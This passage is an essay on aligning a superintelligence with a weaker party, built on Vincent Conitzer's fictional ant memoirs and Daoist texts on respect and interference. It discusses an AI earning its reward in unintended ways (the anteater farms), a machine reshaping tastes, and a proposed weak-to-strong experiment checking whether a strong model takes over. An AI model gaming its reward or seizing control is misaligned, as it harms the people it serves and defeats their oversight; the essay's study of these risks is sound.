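The copper rule would have saved the seabird, but following the weaker party's wishes can also be fatal. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer makes this point in a chapter that imagines ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests. He leaves aside how the ants did it and whether it was fair to the humans. Seven short fictional memoirs describe what happens when the humans sincerely do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts.

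| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Colonies collapse from a disease that the humans never thought to study |
| Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies, and some ants get eaten |
| Familiar tasks, with science only in their spare time | They identify a deadly fungus, but many colonies have collapsed |
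| Give information, without acting directly | They can point out food and predators but cannot explain infection, and the fungus spreads |
| Act on their science, but only in ways the ants can recognize | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill and other "sacred" things unchanged | The ants are safe on Earth, while humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect them |
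| Whatever a council decides the ants would want if they understood | Engineers prepare to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light, and nobody can ask the ants about it |

The anteater farms resemble a familiar worry about AI, that a machine will earn its reward in a way nobody intended. Conitzer adds that in most such stories, people could have foreseen the problem. The ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. He expects a superintelligence to have options that fit human concepts just as badly. He uses ants because no human can give an example of an option that humans could not think of.

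His argument is therefore about instructions, and it applies even to an obedient machine. If people name the tasks, they get only the help they already know how to ask for. If they name a goal and leave the method open, the machine may reach the goal in a way they would hate. They could ask for whatever they would want if they understood more, as in the last memoir, but the question of what they would want may have no answer, because ants that could understand space travel would no longer be much like ants. Huang's copper rule has the same problem because it relies on desires that people form with knowledge of the alternatives, and a superintelligence would have many alternatives that people could not know.

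The comparison with ants probably exaggerates the gap in one respect. Humans, unlike ants, can tell a machine to ask first and to start with something it can undo. People can also follow a simplified explanation of something they could never have discovered. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will surpass people only to a degree that they could still follow with effort and help, which would let them take a useful part in decisions. He sees little reason to count on this, and points out that even quantum physics remains hard to grasp intuitively a century after its initial development.

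He also accepts that people might settle for one of the less ambitious arrangements in the table, as long as they admit what they are giving up. An AI that only answered questions would never build an anteater farm, but it might let people die of something it could have cured if it could not make them understand the cure.

### Between the banquet and the fungus

Zhuangzi's marquis ignores the bird's view of what is good, while most of Conitzer's humans make the opposite mistake and never go beyond what the ants can grasp. Scholars of Daoism disagree about what someone should do between these extremes. Livia Kohn (2026), in *Vida Ética*, says that when we see a person in difficulty we may offer suggestions, but should mostly stay out of the way, however sure we are that we know best. This is close to the arrangement in which the humans only give information and the ants die. Huang (2023),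 in *What's Wrong with Toleration?*, finds a more demanding kind of respect in the *Zhuangzi*, which means not interfering with other people's ways of life and helping them live in those ways when they need it.

Huang's version suggests a rule that a superintelligence may use means people do not understand, but only for ends they already have and whose results they can check. This rule would permit the antifungal, since the ants already avoid dying and would still be living as ants afterwards. It would rule out the anteater farm, which gets ants eaten, and the spaceship, which serves no purpose an ant has ever had. It would not rule out filling the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, so the machine would also need a limit on how many resources it may use to serve people. People would have to forgo any benefit they cannot yet want, which might be a large loss.

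Whoever applied the rule would still have to distinguish helpful treatment, such as medicine, from harmful treatment, such as the marquis's banquet. A vet who treats a sick seabird has to catch it and hold it down, and the bird would resist her at least as hard as it resisted the marquis. It could not tell whether she was helping or harming it until it recovered or died. When a superintelligence proposed something new, people would often be similarly unable to tell whether it would help or harm them until they saw the results.

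The story of Lady Li in chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi* gives a good reason not to judge a superintelligence by whether people are glad afterwards of what it did to them. Lady Li weeps until her collar is soaked when captors take her from her home, but once she has shared the king's bed and eaten his fine meat, she regrets her tears. Zhuangzi uses the story to ask whether the dead regret having clung to life, so Huang does not read it as being about how to treat people. Kohn, drawing partly on Huang, still argues that the abduction was wrong because it took away Lady Li's chance to decide how to live. A superintelligence that could shape people's tastes could make them grateful in the same way for almost anything it did to them.

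Conitzer considers leaving the judgement to the machine, which would be more likely than people to discover moral facts, if there are any. But he asks whether people would accept the result if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. In his last memoir, an all-human council of experts makes the judgement. The experts have no ants to consult, and they disagree about how to interpret what ants do.

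He suggests that aligning a superintelligence well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that it would require solving every other problem in philosophy. He takes the idea from computer science, where researchers still find good approximate solutions to problems they cannot solve efficiently in general. People might likewise find a tolerable answer with a long period of reflection and help from advanced but not yet superhuman AI, if they can avoid a race.

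Patients accept operations they don't understand because earlier patients got better and other doctors can check the surgeon's work. A superintelligence could likewise be required to try each new kind of help on a few volunteers, in a reversible form, and then wait while untreated people judge whether the volunteers are better off. The judges' own tastes would not have changed, which would avoid Lady Li's problem. Such trials would be too slow for a fast epidemic and useless for changes that affect everyone at once. They also assume that the machine does not pick treatments whose harms the judges would miss.

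Researchers could study a small version of the problem now. They could have a weak language model give instructions to a much stronger one in a field the weak model does not understand, and include a danger the weak model cannot recognize. They would test whether the strong model ignored the danger, took over, or dealt with the danger and otherwise followed the weak model's instructions. The researchers could score the results because they would understand the danger, but no human could do so if humanity were the weaker party.
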